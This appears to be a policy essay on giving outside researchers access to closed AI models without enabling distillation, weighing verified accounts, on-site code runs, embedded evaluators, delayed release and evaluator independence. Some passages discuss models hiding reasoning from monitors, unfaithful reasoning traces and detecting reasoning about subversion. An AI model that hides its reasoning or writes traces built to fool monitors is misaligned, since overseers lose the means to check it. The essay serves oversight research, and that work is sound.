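Most secrets lose commercial value over time. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, and Google DeepMind reportedly holds back some papers for six months. Anthropic also lets people apply to use certain retired models at the normal price. Access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet could be particularly valuable because it originally returned its full reasoning.

A developer could similarly release a collection of hidden reasoning traces from an old model, ideally once an open-weight model with visible reasoning has become about as capable. Copiers could then get comparable traces elsewhere, while scientists would gain evidence about a closed model that they couldn't get by studying another model. The developer would first have to remove personal data and dangerous instructions. It would also have to resist training its next model to write presentable traces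 in case it later releases those too. Even then, traces from an old model can't show whether a new one hides more of its reasoning.

A company can publish findings immediately and leave out the training recipe. For example, it could report that a new training method raised scores by 10 points and made the model's traces harder to monitor. Competitors would learn that the method works but would have to rediscover the recipe themselves. Other scientists could act on the warning about monitoring, though they couldn't reproduce the result. The omission would be easier to accept if an outside evaluator who had seen the recipe confirmed the finding.

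### Three cases

The first case is an academic who wants to know whether a closed model's reasoning is faithful. Neither reasoning summaries nor an open-weight substitute will answer that question. It would work best for the developer to run the academic's code on its own systems and return only a handful of numbers. The code could ask the model 500 questions, each with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer, and check whether the reasoning trace mentions the hint whenever the hint changed the answer. If the hint changed 120 answers and the trace mentioned it in 48 of them, the disclosure rate would be 40%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

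The academic would also need to read some traces under supervision and have a firm right to publish. Apollo's pilot shows that OpenAI will accept something similar, because one question in the pilot is whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable. But Apollo negotiated that access as an organisation, and an individual professor has no obvious way to ask for it.

In the second case, a university wants to train a small open model on a stronger model's outputs. An open-weight teacher is usually the best choice, and the university needs no permission beyond the licence to use it. The university might still need a closed teacher if it studies defences against distillation or wants an ability that no open model has. Keeping the outputs at the developer wouldn't work then, because the small model has to learn from them and the university wants to release that model.

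The developer could instead permit the project in writing, with a limit on distinct questions. This would replace what Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, calls a "grey area" with a clear rule. The main leak would come from the university publishing its training data so that others can check the work. Any distiller could then get the traces without passing the identity check. The university could avoid this by publishing the questions, code and student model and sharing the traces only with named reviewers, but the project would then be less open than one with an open-weight teacher.

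The third case is a company that has found a better training method and must decide whether to publish it. Extraction should have little influence on this decision, because a paper doesn't supply a teacher model's answers. The company risks losing its lead over competitors, and it should say so. It could publish any effect on safety at once, show the method to an evaluator, and release the full paper after a fixed period or once a rival has published something equivalent. DeepSeek described its own method for training a reasoning model about four months after OpenAI announced o1, so a delay of several years would probably protect very little. If the method mainly makes models safer, the company has a strong reason to publish immediately.

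The options compare as follows:

| Option | What outsiders get | What still leaks | Who decides | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified accounts with fuller outputs | Log-probabilities, prefill or traces | The quota, and whatever users combine | Developer | Studies that must read a closed model's outputs |
| Running code at the developer | Results and reusable code | Very little, if results are small | Developer | The faithfulness study |
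| Safe harbour | Protection from bans and lawsuits | No extra outputs, but copiers may pose as researchers | Developer, or an independent body | Tests of safeguards |
| Embedded evaluators | Published conclusions about secret evidence | What evaluators remember or disclose | Developer, through contracts | A company's safety claims |
| Open-weight teacher | Whatever the licence allows | The whole model | The model's owner, once | The university's student model |
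| Delayed release | A method, traces or an older model | The same material, at a lower value | Developer | The company's training method |
| Findings without the recipe | Evidence of what a method does | The fact that it works | Developer | Urgent safety findings |

### Objections

Vetted people can leak confidential information. METR has published its approach to protecting such information, and OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. These rules can't stop a determined thief, but companies face the same risk from their own staff. A former Google employee, for example, was convicted of taking confidential files. Six evaluators add little to that risk. METR does pose an unusual problem because it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and could unintentionally carry an idea from one to the other. For academics, the safest approach is to give them less data,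 so that a mistake in vetting does less harm.

Access may also favour people at famous institutions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reports that the programme would start with 10,000 users at a limited number of universities. The programme's rules exclude independent researchers and doctoral students, who do much of the work in most laboratories. OpenAI's API programme has more inclusive stated aims, since the company says it particularly wants to help people with few resources. Publishing the list of institutions it accepts would show whether it does. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month and doesn't explain its rejections, so an unknown applicant can't tell whether they were rejected for their proposal or their institution. A lottery among qualified applicants would be fairer. If the developer ran researchers'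 code itself, it could also admit more people because it would need to trust each of them less.

Exclusion by country is a harder problem. AI for Science bases eligibility on legal residence, so a Chinese citizen settled in London may be able to apply, while a British citizen settled in Shanghai can't. Developers have evidence that the largest extraction campaigns came from Chinese companies, and the law limits whom developers can serve. But a rule based on residence excludes every honest scientist in China, while the operators of those campaigns used false identities to get round such rules. Developers could make exceptions for named scientists where the law allows it, and let only results leave the company. Otherwise these scientists have to rely on open-weight models.

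The most serious objection is that companies would control their critics. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, have said they believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The two also led the 2025 paper that urged developers to keep reasoning traces open to monitoring. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but other employees may well become more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

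Evaluators have reasons to be careful too. METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the need for good relations with companies affected how it designed the exercise and which redactions it challenged. Some supporting details were removed from the report without a note to readers. METR deserves credit for admitting this, and less candid evaluators may face the same pressure.

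Money can make the problem worse. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) notes that Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous third-party assessment of AI companies. An independent fund that chose and paid the assessors would remove part of the conflict, but the companies would still control the building and the data. Without giving copiers anything they could use, the companies could at least let every evaluator and academic say publicly what they weren't allowed to see, as Anthropic has agreed with METR and OpenAI with Apollo.
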